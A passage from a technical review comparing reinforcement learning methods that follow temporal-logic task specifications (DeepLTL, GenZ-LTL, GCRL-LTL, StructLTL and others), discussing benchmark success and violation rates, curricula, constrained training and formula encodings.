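The same analysis explains a difference between the two methods. Jackermeier and Abate trained both in ZoneEnv and found similar success rates on their six standard tasks, although RAD-embeddings took about 40 to 80% more steps. They then added two formulas whose automata have 15 and 19 states. DeepLTL succeeded on 92% and 94% of attempts, and RAD-embeddings on 65% and 66%. Each formula has a three-step route to success, so DeepLTL received an input no longer than in the standard tests, while the RAD network received the whole automaton, which was larger than any in its training. The success rates of RAD-embeddings had standard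 deviations above 30 percentage points across five runs, so some trained agents succeeded much more often than others.

How well DeepLTL handles new sequences depends on its architecture as well as its training sequences. When Jackermeier and Abate replaced the recurrent network with a small Transformer, the success rate fell from 91% to 46% on the worked example and by 3 to 16 percentage points on the other five standard tasks.

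### Twelve visits, six avoid clauses and tasks without end

Jackermeier and Abate tested longer sequences directly, using LetterWorld tasks with twelve visits in a row and tasks with six visits that each had a letter to avoid. DeepLTL had trained on sequences of at most three steps. The comparison method, GCRL-LTL, trains its policy to reach one proposition at a time.

| Task | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
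|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve visits | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Six visits with avoid clauses | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

DeepLTL succeeded on 97% of attempts at a task with three visits and three avoid clauses. If errors only accumulated with length, it would complete a task twice as long about 94% of the time (0.97²), which is close to its score on six visits. This suggests that doubling the length did not make individual subgoals harder. Guo and colleagues later saw DeepLTL's success fall as sequences grew from two to ten visits, so this result may depend on how the agent was trained and tested.

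The 13% for LTL2Action is surprising because Vaezipoor and colleagues reported an average reward of 0.98 on almost the same kind of task. Jackermeier and Abate trained LTL2Action on a different set of reach and reach-avoid formulas, for 15 million steps instead of 20 million. Even when their version succeeded, it took 56 moves on average, about three times as many as six visits should need. It seems to have been much worse at navigating, so its failures are weak evidence of how well its network processes deep formulas.

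For infinite tasks, the program repeats the accepting loop a fixed number of times and gives the policy the resulting finite sequence. Jackermeier and Abate counted how many times the agent completed the loop in an episode:

| Environment | Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | GF (e ∧ (¬a U f)) | 6.7 | 17.8 |
| LetterWorld | Visit a, b, c and d forever, never e or f | 1.5 | 3.1 |
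| ZoneEnv | Visit blue and green forever | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| ZoneEnv | Visit blue, green and yellow forever, never magenta | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| FlatWorld | Visit two overlaps of regions forever | 7.2 | 12.1 |
| FlatWorld | Visit one overlap and two regions forever, never green | 4.6 | 7.0 |

DeepLTL completed more loops on every task, but its advantage was small in ZoneEnv. These counts measure speed as much as reliability, and they do not show how often the agents broke their avoid clauses.

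In tasks such as F G blue, "eventually stay in blue forever", the automaton cannot detect when the agent intends to stay, so the agent has an extra action that commits it to staying. After that, leaving blue counts as failure. DeepLTL stayed in the zone for an average of 563 steps after committing, compared with 266 for GCRL-LTL. The training distribution probably helped, since the last ZoneEnv stage includes sequences that require reaching a colour and avoiding every assignment except that colour.

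### Training without stages

To test the curriculum, Jackermeier and Abate trained DeepLTL in LetterWorld without it, using three-step sequences from the beginning. They report that the curriculum made learning faster and reduced the variation between five training runs. They published only learning curves for this comparison, not final success rates, and measured performance on tasks of about the training length. The ablation therefore suggests that the curriculum helps agents learn the training tasks, but it does not test whether the curriculum helps with longer formulas.

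A curriculum also can't help if the agent never gets past the first stage. ConveyorWorld is a grid where the agent must choose between two one-way conveyor belts and then search a room. Jackermeier and colleagues found that using several stages did not improve performance there. Many training runs failed to learn even the single visits of the first stage.

The RAD-embeddings sampler mixes short and long tasks throughout, with no stages of increasing difficulty, and pretraining separates learning to interpret the task from learning to move. GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL have no curriculum either, because an agent that receives one subgoal at a time has no sequence to lengthen. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) introduces GenZ-LTL, which trains on subgoals drawn uniformly at random. Each subgoal has one assignment to reach and a set of assignments to avoid, and a new one is drawn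 as soon as the agent completes the current one.

Guo and colleagues argue that this avoids the problem of unfamiliar sequences. In their view, DeepLTL does well on the ZoneEnv formulas from its original tests because it probably met the underlying sequences in training, and does worse on formulas that lead to longer ones. They compared the methods on four earlier formulas and four more complex ones in each environment:

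| Environment and formulas | RAD-embeddings | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, earlier | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| LetterWorld, more complex | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| ZoneEnv, earlier | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ZoneEnv, more complex | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

GenZ-LTL's performance barely dropped, as expected from the argument. But GCRL-LTL's policy also receives one proposition at a time, so it never has to interpret a long sequence, yet its performance dropped more than DeepLTL's in both environments. Unfamiliar sequences therefore cannot be the only reason for these drops.

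The extra steps that more complex formulas require explain a good part of these drops in success rate. In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL needed 2.3 times as many steps on the more complex formulas. If its risk of failure per step had stayed the same, its success rate would have fallen from 0.91 to about 0.81, but it fell only to 0.87, so there is no sign here that longer sequences confused the agent. In LetterWorld, the same calculation predicts a fall from 0.87 to 0.82. The actual rate was 0.76, so something besides the number of steps may have made these formulas harder.

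DeepLTL almost never violated a formula in LetterWorld, so nearly all of its failures were timeouts. When it succeeded on the complex formulas, it took only about 11 of the 75 allowed moves, so in the failed attempts it must have got stuck rather than just been slow. Guo and colleagues always executed the agent's preferred action, which in a grid can trap an agent in a loop that an occasional random move would break.

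In ZoneEnv, RAD-embeddings fell to a success rate of 0.70, below the 0.86 predicted from the extra work. It also violated very few of the complex formulas. Its successful attempts took almost 650 of the 1,000 available steps on average, so many of the unsuccessful ones probably ran out of time.

GenZ-LTL trains without a curriculum, but it also treats avoid clauses as hard constraints and reduces the agent's observations to what matters for the current subgoal. Either of these changes could account for its high scores, so the scores don't show that training without a curriculum is better.

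### Has anyone varied only the sampler?

None of these studies trains one complete method on several samplers and compares the results on the same unfamiliar formulas. Yalcinkaya and colleagues come closest with an experiment in LetterWorld. They trained three sets of policies on top of one frozen network pretrained on RAD automata. The first set used RAD tasks, the second used up to five single-step reach-avoid tasks in parallel, and the third used up to two tasks with redemption, each with one or two steps.

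All three generalized well beyond their own training tasks. The policies in the second group were trained only on one-step tasks, but they satisfied 90% of the full range of RAD tasks.

This suggests that the policy's own training distribution matters little once the network can read automata. Pretraining had already made it possible for a single linear layer to pick out the next letter from the 32 numbers. The policy mainly had to learn to reach that letter without touching forbidden ones, and one-step tasks are enough to practise that. The experiment doesn't show how much the sampler matters for training the network that reads the automata, because all three cases used a network pretrained on RAD tasks.

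Jackermeier and Abate also tried training LTL2Action on more complex formulas than the usual reach and reach-avoid tasks, and found that it performed worse. They give no figures, but the result suggests that a broader sampler can make the training tasks too hard to learn. In their later benchmark, Jackermeier and colleagues used comparable training tasks for all methods with a curriculum, so that differences in performance would reflect the methods rather than the sampler.

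The missing experiment would be simple to run with DeepLTL. Researchers could end its curriculum at sequences of two, three or six steps, keep the network and the amount of training the same, and test each version on twelve-step sequences. If the versions scored similarly, the length of the training sequences would matter less than the agent's ability to navigate.

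## Avoid clauses that agents break: GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL

An agent can make every visit that a formula requires and still fail because it touched a forbidden zone on the way. Under the usual reward, risking a violation can be the best strategy. Suppose an agent in ZoneEnv can reach green in 100 steps by passing close to a blue zone, or in 150 steps by going around it. The reward is 1 for success and −1 for a violation, discounted by a factor of 0.998 per step. The detour is worth 0.998¹⁵⁰, or 0.74. The short route is worth 0.82 if it succeeds and −0.90 if the agent touches blue halfway, so it has the higher expected reward as long as the risk of touching blue is below about 4.5%. More training would not remove these violations, because the agent is already maximizing its reward. Guo and colleagues argue that a penalty at the end of the episode is a poor way to achieve safety, especially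 when avoiding and reaching conflict.

Test formulas can also forbid more propositions at once than training formulas did. DeepLTL's LetterWorld curriculum never forbids more than three letters. In *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives*, Qiu, Mao and Zhu (2023) found that LTL2Action succeeded in 93% of episodes on ZoneEnv tasks with one forbidden colour at a time. When they forbade an additional colour in the second half of the task, success fell to 34%. The harder formula, F (a ∧ X (¬b U c)) ∧ G ¬d, also has a different structure from the avoidance tasks in training, so the extra colour may not explain the whole drop.

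### Masking actions at test time

GCRL-LTL, introduced by Qiu and colleagues, does not train its policy to avoid anything. During training, the policy receives a reward of 1 for reaching the requested colour and no penalty for crossing other colours.

As in DeepLTL, a program searches the formula's Büchi automaton for routes to an accepting loop. GCRL-LTL picks the route with the lowest total weight. Going from goal gᵢ to goal gⱼ has weight −log V(s, gᵢ, gⱼ), where V is a learned estimate of how well the agent can make that trip from the current state s. Minimizing the sum of these weights maximizes the product of the estimates, so the chosen route is roughly the one the agent is most likely to complete. Qiu and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a building of 16 rooms, two of them with obstacles. The same agent succeeded on 86 to 97% of attempts at each of eight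 formulas, but only on 53 to 72% when the program chose routes at random.

The planner doesn't consider whether the agent can stay safe along the route, which Qiu and colleagues list as a limitation. Avoidance comes in only while the agent is moving. At each step:

1. The program estimates the value V(s, g) of every forbidden proposition g, as if g were the goal, and picks the highest.
2. If this value is below a threshold, the agent heads for its target as if nothing were forbidden.
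3. Otherwise, the program masks the action that leads most directly to the forbidden zone, and chooses the best of the remaining actions for reaching the target.
4. With continuous controls, it also adds a movement away from the forbidden zone.

This requires a short list of actions to compare, so the researchers first trained four movement skills for the robot, one for each direction.

They tried several thresholds on avoidance tasks, with the following success rates:

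| Threshold | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZoneEnv | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LetterWorld | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The threshold works like a safety distance. If the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a zone and nothing before then, a zone it can reliably reach in n steps has a value of about γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. In ZoneEnv, where γ = 0.998, a threshold of 0.85 corresponds to about 80 steps. In LetterWorld, where γ = 0.94, the best threshold of 0.92 corresponds to between one and two moves.

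No single distance suits every formula. If a formula forbids one colour, keeping 80 steps away from its two zones barely restricts the agent. If it forbids three of the four colours, six of the eight zones are off limits and the agent will nearly always be within 80 steps of one, so it will spend much of the episode dodging. A shorter distance would help but leave the agent less room to turn. The method also reacts only to the forbidden zone with the highest value, so dodging one zone can take the agent into another. If the target lies just behind a forbidden zone, the method may mask the action the agent needs to approach the target. The value is also a poor measure of danger, because it estimates how soon the agent could reach the zone if it tried, not how likely it is to enter by accident.

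Masking did carry over to the formula with the additional forbidden colour, and GCRL-LTL succeeded on it 93% of the time. GCRL-LTL also succeeded on about 99% of LetterWorld tasks with sequences of up to 15 visits or with twelve conjuncts, though none of these had avoid clauses. LTL2Action succeeded on 48% of the sequences and 57% of the tasks with twelve conjuncts. This comparison probably exaggerates GCRL-LTL's advantage, because Qiu and colleagues' version of LTL2Action succeeded on only 66% of tasks from the sampler it was trained on, whereas Vaezipoor and colleagues had reported 100%.

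### Avoidance as a constraint

GenZ-LTL trains its policy to avoid assignments as well as reach them. Each subgoal σ = (α⁺, A⁻) pairs one assignment to reach with a set of assignments to avoid, and at test time a program takes both from the automaton. An assignment belongs in A⁻ only if it leads away from every path to acceptance, so the agent doesn't have to avoid an assignment just because it belongs to a different path.

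Four colours, at most one of which is true at a time, give 4 × 2³ = 32 subgoals with a colour to reach. The training sampler draws them uniformly, so the agent practises every one, including those that forbid all three other colours. LetterWorld has 12 × 2¹¹ = 24,576 such subgoals, and a typical one forbids five or six letters. GenZ-LTL therefore trains on much larger forbidden sets than DeepLTL does.

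The reward is 1 for completing the subgoal and 0 otherwise. A separate cost signal h is 1 if the agent is somewhere forbidden and −1 if not. One critic, a network that estimates future outcomes, learns the expected reward V_r. A cost critic learns the worst cost still to come:

V_h(s, σ) = max over t of h(s_t, σ).

If this maximum is −1, the agent never enters a forbidden zone. A state is feasible for a subgoal if some policy can stay safe from there. Writing S_σ for the set of feasible states, Guo and colleagues state the objective as

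maximize over π: E [ V_r(s, σ) · 1(s ∈ S_σ) − V_h(s, σ) · 1(s ∉ S_σ) ],

subject to V_h(s, σ) ≤ 0 for every feasible starting state.

The agent should therefore be as fast as it can without breaking the avoid clause. If a violation is inevitable, the agent should focus only on minimizing it.

The set S_σ is unknown during training, so the researchers replace the constraint with a multiplier λ that depends on the state:

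min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: E [ min(ρ A_r, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_r) − λ(s, σ) · ((1−γ) J_h + ρ A_h) ].

Here ρ is the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A_r measures how much better than usual the action is for reaching the target, A_h measures how much it raises the worst cost, and J_h is the worst cost under the old policy. The "clip" term is a standard way to keep each update small.

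A network outputs the multiplier, which grows in states where the constraint is broken and shrinks towards zero where it holds by a wide margin. A fixed penalty lets the agent trade risk for speed at the same rate everywhere. With a multiplier, the penalty for risk near a forbidden zone keeps rising while violations continue, and the agent can still move fast in open space. The constraint is strict only in theory, because both critics are learned estimates. A cost critic fitted to outcomes of −1 and 1 predicts something like their average, so violations can still occur when its value is below zero.

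### Merging everything forbidden into one signal

A policy that receives the subgoal as a list of bits needs |AP| + 2^|AP| bits, where |AP| is the number of propositions, so four propositions require 20 bits and ten require 1,034. The policy must also learn which part of its observation belongs to which proposition, for every combination.

GenZ-LTL avoids this through observation reduction. Once the subgoal is fixed, a zone's colour matters only because it determines whether the agent should reach or avoid the zone. In ZoneEnv, a program takes the lidar readings for the target colour as the "reach" signal and the smallest distance to any forbidden colour in each direction as the "avoid" signal. This reduces four sets of readings to two and removes colours that are irrelevant to the subgoal. In LetterWorld, the program marks each square as reach, avoid or neutral. The policy needs no description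 of its task beyond these reduced observations.

This works only if all propositions have the same kind of sensor, differing at most by a simple transformation such as a rotation, and if a program can pick out the readings that belong to each proposition.

### One formula across five methods

Take one of the ZoneEnv formulas from Guo and colleagues' comparison, which used 16 formulas, five training runs per method and 100 episodes per run:

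¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green).

The agent has to reach blue without touching magenta or yellow, and then reach green. Nothing is forbidden after it reaches blue, so every violation happens on the way there.

| Method | What the policy receives at the start | Success | Violation | Timeout | Steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the syntax tree of the whole formula | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 421 |
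| GCRL-LTL | "reach blue", while a program masks actions | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 303 |
| DeepLTL | (blue, avoid magenta and yellow), (green) | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 222 |
| RAD-embeddings | a numerical summary of the automaton | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 301 |
| GenZ-LTL | distances to blue and to the nearest forbidden zone | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 253 |

DeepLTL is the fastest, but three quarters of its failures are violations. GenZ-LTL takes 14% more steps and breaks the formula about a fifth as often, as one would expect if a fixed penalty leads agents to trade safety for speed. GCRL-LTL and RAD-embeddings are slower than both and still violate the formula 6% of the time, so caution alone doesn't explain the difference. LTL2Action's success rate had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so its figures are a poor guide to a typical run.

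### Which formulas can an agent break?

The published averages make avoidance look easier than it is, because an agent cannot permanently break seven of the 16 formulas. For example, under F (blue ∧ (¬yellow U green)), an agent that touches yellow before green can return to blue and try again. DeepLTL, RAD-embeddings and GenZ-LTL have violation rates of zero on these seven formulas. GCRL-LTL has rates of 2 to 15% on six of them, presumably because its evaluation treats entering a zone that the current step forbids as a permanent violation.

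The next table covers seven of the nine formulas that an agent can break. It lists the success rate first, then the violation rate. The first four formulas are from LetterWorld.

| Formula | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | RAD-embeddings | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F d ∧ (¬f U (d ∧ F b)) | 0.66 / 0.14 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.91 / 0.01 | 0.90 / 0.07 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))) | 0.75 / 0.14 | 0.72 / 0.09 | 0.81 / 0.01 | 0.86 / 0.08 | 0.96 / 0.00 |
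| ¬(j ∨ b ∨ d) U (a ∧ (¬c U (f ∧ F (g ∧ (¬d U e))))) | 0.29 / 0.33 | 0.59 / 0.14 | 0.71 / 0.03 | 0.73 / 0.17 | 0.94 / 0.00 |
| ¬(f ∨ g) U (a ∧ (¬b U c) ∧ F (d ∧ (¬e U f))) | 0.20 / 0.47 | 0.63 / 0.09 | 0.75 / 0.02 | 0.76 / 0.13 | 0.93 / 0.00 |
| F blue ∧ (¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow)) | 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.88 / 0.03 | 0.89 / 0.04 | 0.90 / 0.08 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| ¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)) | 0.82 / 0.08 | 0.86 / 0.06 | 0.91 / 0.04 | 0.93 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
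| ((green ∨ blue) ⇒ (¬yellow U magenta)) U yellow | 0.94 / 0.02 | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.97 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

GenZ-LTL has the lowest violation rate or ties for it on every formula. In LetterWorld, DeepLTL's violation rates are low partly because it was set to always execute its preferred action. When Guo and colleagues let DeepLTL sample actions at random instead, it succeeded more often but also violated more formulas, while GenZ-LTL's results stayed about the same.

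DeepLTL's average violation rate on the four more complex ZoneEnv formulas is 3%, but all of its violations come from the only one that an agent can break:

¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ (¬green U (yellow ∧ F (green ∧ (¬blue U magenta))))).

DeepLTL broke this formula in 12% of episodes, and GenZ-LTL in 1%.

### Longer sequences, new colours and endless tasks

Guo and colleagues then tested sequences of up to twelve visits without avoid clauses, and sequences that forbid two colours at every step. For tasks with avoid clauses, they count avoiding and reaching separately, so their longest sequence, of length ten, has only five visits. They allowed 2,000 steps per episode. GenZ-LTL kept a high success rate and almost never broke an avoid clause, while DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL deteriorated faster as sequences grew.

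Next, they added colours that the agent had never seen. The formulas had three visits, each with two forbidden colours.

| Colours in the environment | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Violation rate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Steps when successful | 307 | 315 | 313 | 323 |

The other methods cannot be run on this test without retraining, because they give each colour its own fixed encoding. The flat curve follows almost directly from observation reduction. A purple target produces the same "reach" signal as a green one, and the network doesn't see irrelevant zones, however many there are. Since the network receives nothing new, the test shows that the program can route an unfamiliar sensor to the right input. Every step forbids two colours throughout, so larger forbidden sets remain untested.

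Another experiment enlarged the forbidden area by using bigger zones or up to five zones per forbidden colour. All methods performed worse, though GenZ-LTL still had the highest success rates and the fewest violations.

The tests on infinite tasks used episodes ten times as long as those in training and measured how often the agent broke the permanent avoid clause.

| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
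|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld: repeat e and then f without touching a between them, never c or d | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| LetterWorld: visit a, b and c forever, never e, f or i | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| LetterWorld: visit a, c and k and repeat e then g forever, never i or j | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| ZoneEnv: visit blue and green forever, never yellow or magenta | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| ZoneEnv: visit blue, yellow and green forever, never magenta | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
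| ZoneEnv: reach yellow and stay, never touch another colour | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

GenZ-LTL was also faster. On the first ZoneEnv task it completed 55 loops on average, compared with 30 for each of the others. The high violation rates mostly reflect the length of the episodes, because even a small risk adds up when an agent has to keep working. If the risk is constant over time, a rate of 0.39 in 10,000 steps corresponds to about 5% per 1,000 steps, which is in line with DeepLTL's results on finite tasks. GenZ-LTL's rate of 0.07 corresponds to 0.7%.

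GenZ-LTL's lead over DeepLTL was largest when a four-legged robot replaced the simple one. On the four earlier ZoneEnv formulas, GenZ-LTL succeeded 95% of the time and DeepLTL 9%. On the four more complex ones, they succeeded 93% and 0% of the time. An episode ends immediately if this robot falls headfirst, and GenZ-LTL treats falling as another constraint. Guo and colleagues believe that DeepLTL's simple penalty kept it from learning coordinated walking. When an agent can barely walk, its success rate is little evidence of how well it interprets formulas, so this result concerns learning to move more than generalization.

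### Separating the constraint from the reduced observation

To separate the effects of the constraint and the reduced observation, Guo and colleagues used a version of ZoneEnv with one zone per colour and the forbidden zone always between the agent and its target. They compared DeepLTL, the full GenZ-LTL, and a version of GenZ-LTL that keeps the constraint but receives the complete observation and a list of bits representing the subgoal.

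The version with only the constraint was safer than DeepLTL, and adding observation reduction improved performance further. The constraint therefore seems to help even without simplified observations, though DeepLTL also differs in its curriculum and in how it encodes the task. The encoding of sequences should matter little when there is only one subgoal. The experiment doesn't test the fourth combination, a reduced observation with an ordinary penalty, so we can't tell how much safer the reduction alone would make an agent. The reduction might account for much of the improvement, since an agent that sees all forbidden zones as one signal has far less to learn.

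### Two objections to GenZ-LTL

Jackermeier and colleagues object that the method depends on observation reduction designed for a particular environment, and that none of the other five algorithms in their benchmark needs this. Guo and colleagues agree that the rule for merging observations depends on the sensors, but argue that the idea applies widely. For example, a self-driving car could use image segmentation to label pedestrians and other cars as "avoid" and its lane as "reach". They also argue that if every proposition had its own type of sensor, the number of combinations would make learning intractable for any method.

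The driving example is plausible, but Guo and colleagues did not test it. It needs more than a labelling function, because observation reduction also requires knowing what would be true at places the agent can see but has not reached. Some propositions, such as "the robot is moving fast", have no location, and they acknowledge that adapting to new propositions of this kind remains an open problem.

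The other objection is that the agent is myopic, so it would pick the wrong room half the time in Vaezipoor and colleagues' example with the locked doors. Myopia can also make avoid clauses harder to satisfy. If the current subgoal is to reach a blue zone and the next one forbids magenta, the agent should choose a blue zone that magenta zones don't surround, but it sees the restriction on magenta only after it has reached a blue zone.

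Guo and colleagues reply that looking ahead has drawbacks too. Besides the risk of unfamiliar sequences, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, and the agent may be unable to see the later targets yet. To illustrate this, they trained GenZ-LTL and DeepLTL with half of the environment hidden, and GenZ-LTL had more successes and fewer violations. But hiding the later targets removes the main benefit of looking ahead, so this experiment doesn't show how much myopia hurts performance when the agent could have used the information.

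The step counts are more informative. GenZ-LTL took 14 to 16% more steps than DeepLTL on the three earlier ZoneEnv formulas that need two or three visits, and 16% more on the fourth, which needs only one visit and so requires no looking ahead. The extra steps are therefore more likely to come from caution than from myopia. This is reassuring only for environments like ZoneEnv, where a poor choice of zone wastes time but never makes the rest of the task impossible. Jackermeier and colleagues later measured the effect of myopia in environments where a poor choice can make the rest impossible.

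GenZ-LTL can recover from choosing a subgoal it cannot reach. In the task ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta), the agent may first look for a place where blue and green overlap, although none exists. The baselines got stuck, but GenZ-LTL abandons a subgoal that takes somewhat longer than the slowest success in training. It then switches to magenta, avoiding yellow throughout. However, switching cannot undo a step that made the task impossible. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may report failure on a formula that a different order of subgoals would have satisfied.

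## New combinations of known propositions: StructLTL

GenZ-LTL could handle new colours because every colour in ZoneEnv has the same kind of sensor and no two colours are ever true at the same time. A delivery robot, by contrast, can stand in a marked region while carrying two objects, which makes three propositions true at once. Five propositions allow up to 32 truth assignments, and ten allow up to 1,024. If an agent treats every assignment as a separate goal, it can't use what it learned about achieving "a" and "b" separately to achieve both at once.

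In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) proposed giving the policy short Boolean formulas instead of sets of assignments. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into an agent called StructLTL in a fuller paper with the same title. That paper includes their only experiment that keeps a class of combinations out of training.

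### Sixteen assignments in a warehouse

In the Warehouse environment, a simulated agent moves continuously across a plane and can pick up and drop vases and crates, which start each episode in random places. Three regions stay fixed: region A, region B and the door. The propositions *vase* and *crate* mean that the agent is carrying that object. Because the regions don't overlap, only 16 of the 32 assignments can occur:

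| Position | Carrying nothing | Carrying a vase | Carrying a crate | Carrying both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No region | ∅ | {vase} | {crate} | {vase, crate} |
| Region A | {A} | **{A, vase}** | {A, crate} | {A, vase, crate} |
| Region B | {B} | {B, vase} | {B, crate} | {B, vase, crate} |
| Door | {door} | {door, vase} | {door, crate} | {door, vase, crate} |

The formula A ∧ vase ∧ ¬crate means "in region A, carrying a vase and no crate". Only the assignment in bold satisfies it. The four assignments in its row satisfy A, and the four in its column satisfy vase ∧ ¬crate. An agent that can reach any row and any column should be able to reach any cell, including one it has never had as a goal.

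DeepLTL's input hides this structure. It adds up one embedding per assignment, so *vase* becomes a sum of eight embeddings and *A* a sum of four. Training on *vase* also adjusts the embedding of {A, vase}, so when Giuri and colleagues argue that earlier methods treat different assignments as completely separate goals, the claim is slightly too strong for DeepLTL. But the network still has to learn from examples which assignments have something in common.

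### From automaton transitions to short formulas

StructLTL searches the Büchi automaton for paths to success in the same way as DeepLTL. For each step on a path, a program then looks for a short formula that is true for exactly the assignments in the reach set. Writing δ for the automaton's transition function and qᵢ for its states, the reach formula βᵢ⁺ has to satisfy

a ⊨ βᵢ⁺ if and only if δ(qᵢ, a) = qᵢ₊₁, for every reachable assignment a.

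The program constructs an avoid formula βᵢ⁻ in the same way. One of the test tasks is

¬(A ∨ door) U (vase ∧ B),

which means bringing a vase to region B without first entering region A or the door. Two assignments complete the task, {B, vase} and {B, vase, crate}, and eight break it, namely those in the rows for region A and the door. DeepLTL receives ten embeddings in two sums. StructLTL receives the reach formula vase ∧ B and the avoid formula A ∨ door.

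Finding the shortest formula for a set of assignments is intractable in general, unless P = NP. Giuri and colleagues therefore prepare a list of candidate formulas from templates such as "any of these", "all of these" and "all of these but none of those". The program works out which assignments satisfy each candidate and picks the shortest candidate that matches the set. If none matches, it writes out every assignment in full, which is much less informative. For example, vase ∧ ¬crate would become four clauses that each mention all five propositions.

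The 2026 version also limits the avoid formula to only those assignments that make the task impossible or undo earlier progress on the path. If a reach formula contains an "or", this version creates a separate sequence for each alternative and uses the value function to choose between them.

### Encoding "not", "and" and "or"

StructLTL's encoder works on formulas in disjunctive normal form, which is an "or" of clauses where each clause is an "and" of propositions or negated propositions, such as (A ∧ ¬vase) ∨ door. In this form, "not" applies only to single propositions, so the encoder never has to negate a longer expression. One small network combines the parts of each clause, and another combines the clauses. Neither network's output depends on the order of its inputs.

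The same "and" network processes every clause, so what it learns from A ∧ vase can carry over to B ∧ crate. Kuo and colleagues relied on a similar argument when they assembled networks from a formula's operators, but their agent also had to learn what "until" and "next" mean. In StructLTL, the automaton handles time, so the network only has to handle Boolean logic. The "or" network matters only for what the agent must avoid, because the program has already split up any reach formula that contains an "or".

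### Attention to later subgoals

For each step i of the sequence, the encodings of the reach and avoid formulas together form a list of numbers zᵢ. An attention mechanism compares the current step, z₁, with every step in the sequence and gives each one a score sᵢ. It then adds a weighted mixture of all the steps to z₁, with weights proportional to

exp(sᵢ − m(i − 1)).

The penalty m(i − 1) gives later steps less weight. Jackermeier and colleagues set m to 0.5 in their navigation environment and to 5 in Warehouse. If all scores were equal, the second step would have 61% of the first step's weight in the navigation environment, but only 0.7% in Warehouse. Unless the network learns much higher scores for later steps, the Warehouse policy is nearly myopic.

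The navigation environment, ZoneEnv-NM, is a version of ZoneEnv in which all green zones disappear once the agent enters a purple one, so the agent must visit green first to satisfy F purple ∧ F green. StructLTL succeeded in 95% of episodes, DeepLTL in 90% and GenZ-LTL in 51%. GenZ-LTL's rate is about what an agent would achieve by picking the order at random. For F ((purple ∨ red) ∧ F green), where the agent should choose red, StructLTL succeeded in 95% of episodes, DeepLTL in 77% and GenZ-LTL in 49%.

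An ablation in the same environment supports the use of attention. A policy that received only the first step learned quickly but then stopped improving. A policy with a recurrent network in place of attention did better than that, but worse than the one with attention.

StructLTL trained on sequences of at most two steps and still achieved high success rates on random sequences of up to twelve. Its success rates fell with length but stayed above the baselines' throughout. Under the penalty, with m at 0.5, the twelfth step has a weight factor of about 0.004, so the policy's input for a twelve-step sequence is much like its input for the first few steps alone. Like LTL2Action's test with eight rounds, this test measures whether the agent can keep going more than whether it can interpret a long sequence.

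### Chess pieces to reach and avoid

Giuri and colleagues tested the 2025 version in ChessWorld, where the agent is a white king on a board with five black pieces. Each black piece has a proposition that is true on the piece's own square and on every square it attacks. Several propositions are true at once on many squares, and 12 different non-empty assignments occur.

This version encoded each formula's syntax tree with a graph network and the sequence with a recurrent network. The baselines were DeepLTL and DeepLTL with a Transformer that could in principle learn how assignments relate to each other. All three agents trained on the same tasks for 15 million steps. The table gives average success rates over five training runs.

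| Tasks | Example | DeepLTL | With Transformer | Boolean formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to avoid | F ((rook ∧ queen) ∧ F bishop) | 99% | 71% | 99% |
| Avoid two pieces | ¬(pawn ∨ bishop) U (bishop ∧ rook) | 92% | 58% | 95% |
| Avoid three, reach a combination | ¬(bishop ∨ knight ∨ pawn) U (rook ∧ queen) | 69% | 52% | 83% |
| Avoid four, reach one piece | ¬(bishop ∨ rook ∨ knight ∨ pawn) U queen | 91% | 77% | 93% |
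| Avoid all five until reaching a combination | ¬(bishop ∨ rook ∨ knight ∨ pawn ∨ queen) U (queen ∧ pawn) | 67% | 42% | 74% |
| Reach one piece without another | ¬queen U (bishop ∧ ¬pawn) | 92% | 81% | 91% |

Giuri and colleagues also increased the number of pieces to avoid from one to five, and all methods got worse. The table suggests that the target matters at least as much. The agent with Boolean formulas did better at reaching a single piece while avoiding four pieces than at reaching a combination while avoiding three. Fewer squares satisfy a combination, so the king has fewer safe routes to its target.

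The advantage of Boolean formulas was largest on tasks that required staying somewhere forever, such as F G (rook ∧ queen), where the success rate was 77%, compared with 36% for DeepLTL. The standard deviations were 37 and 44 percentage points, so some training runs almost always succeeded and others hardly ever did.

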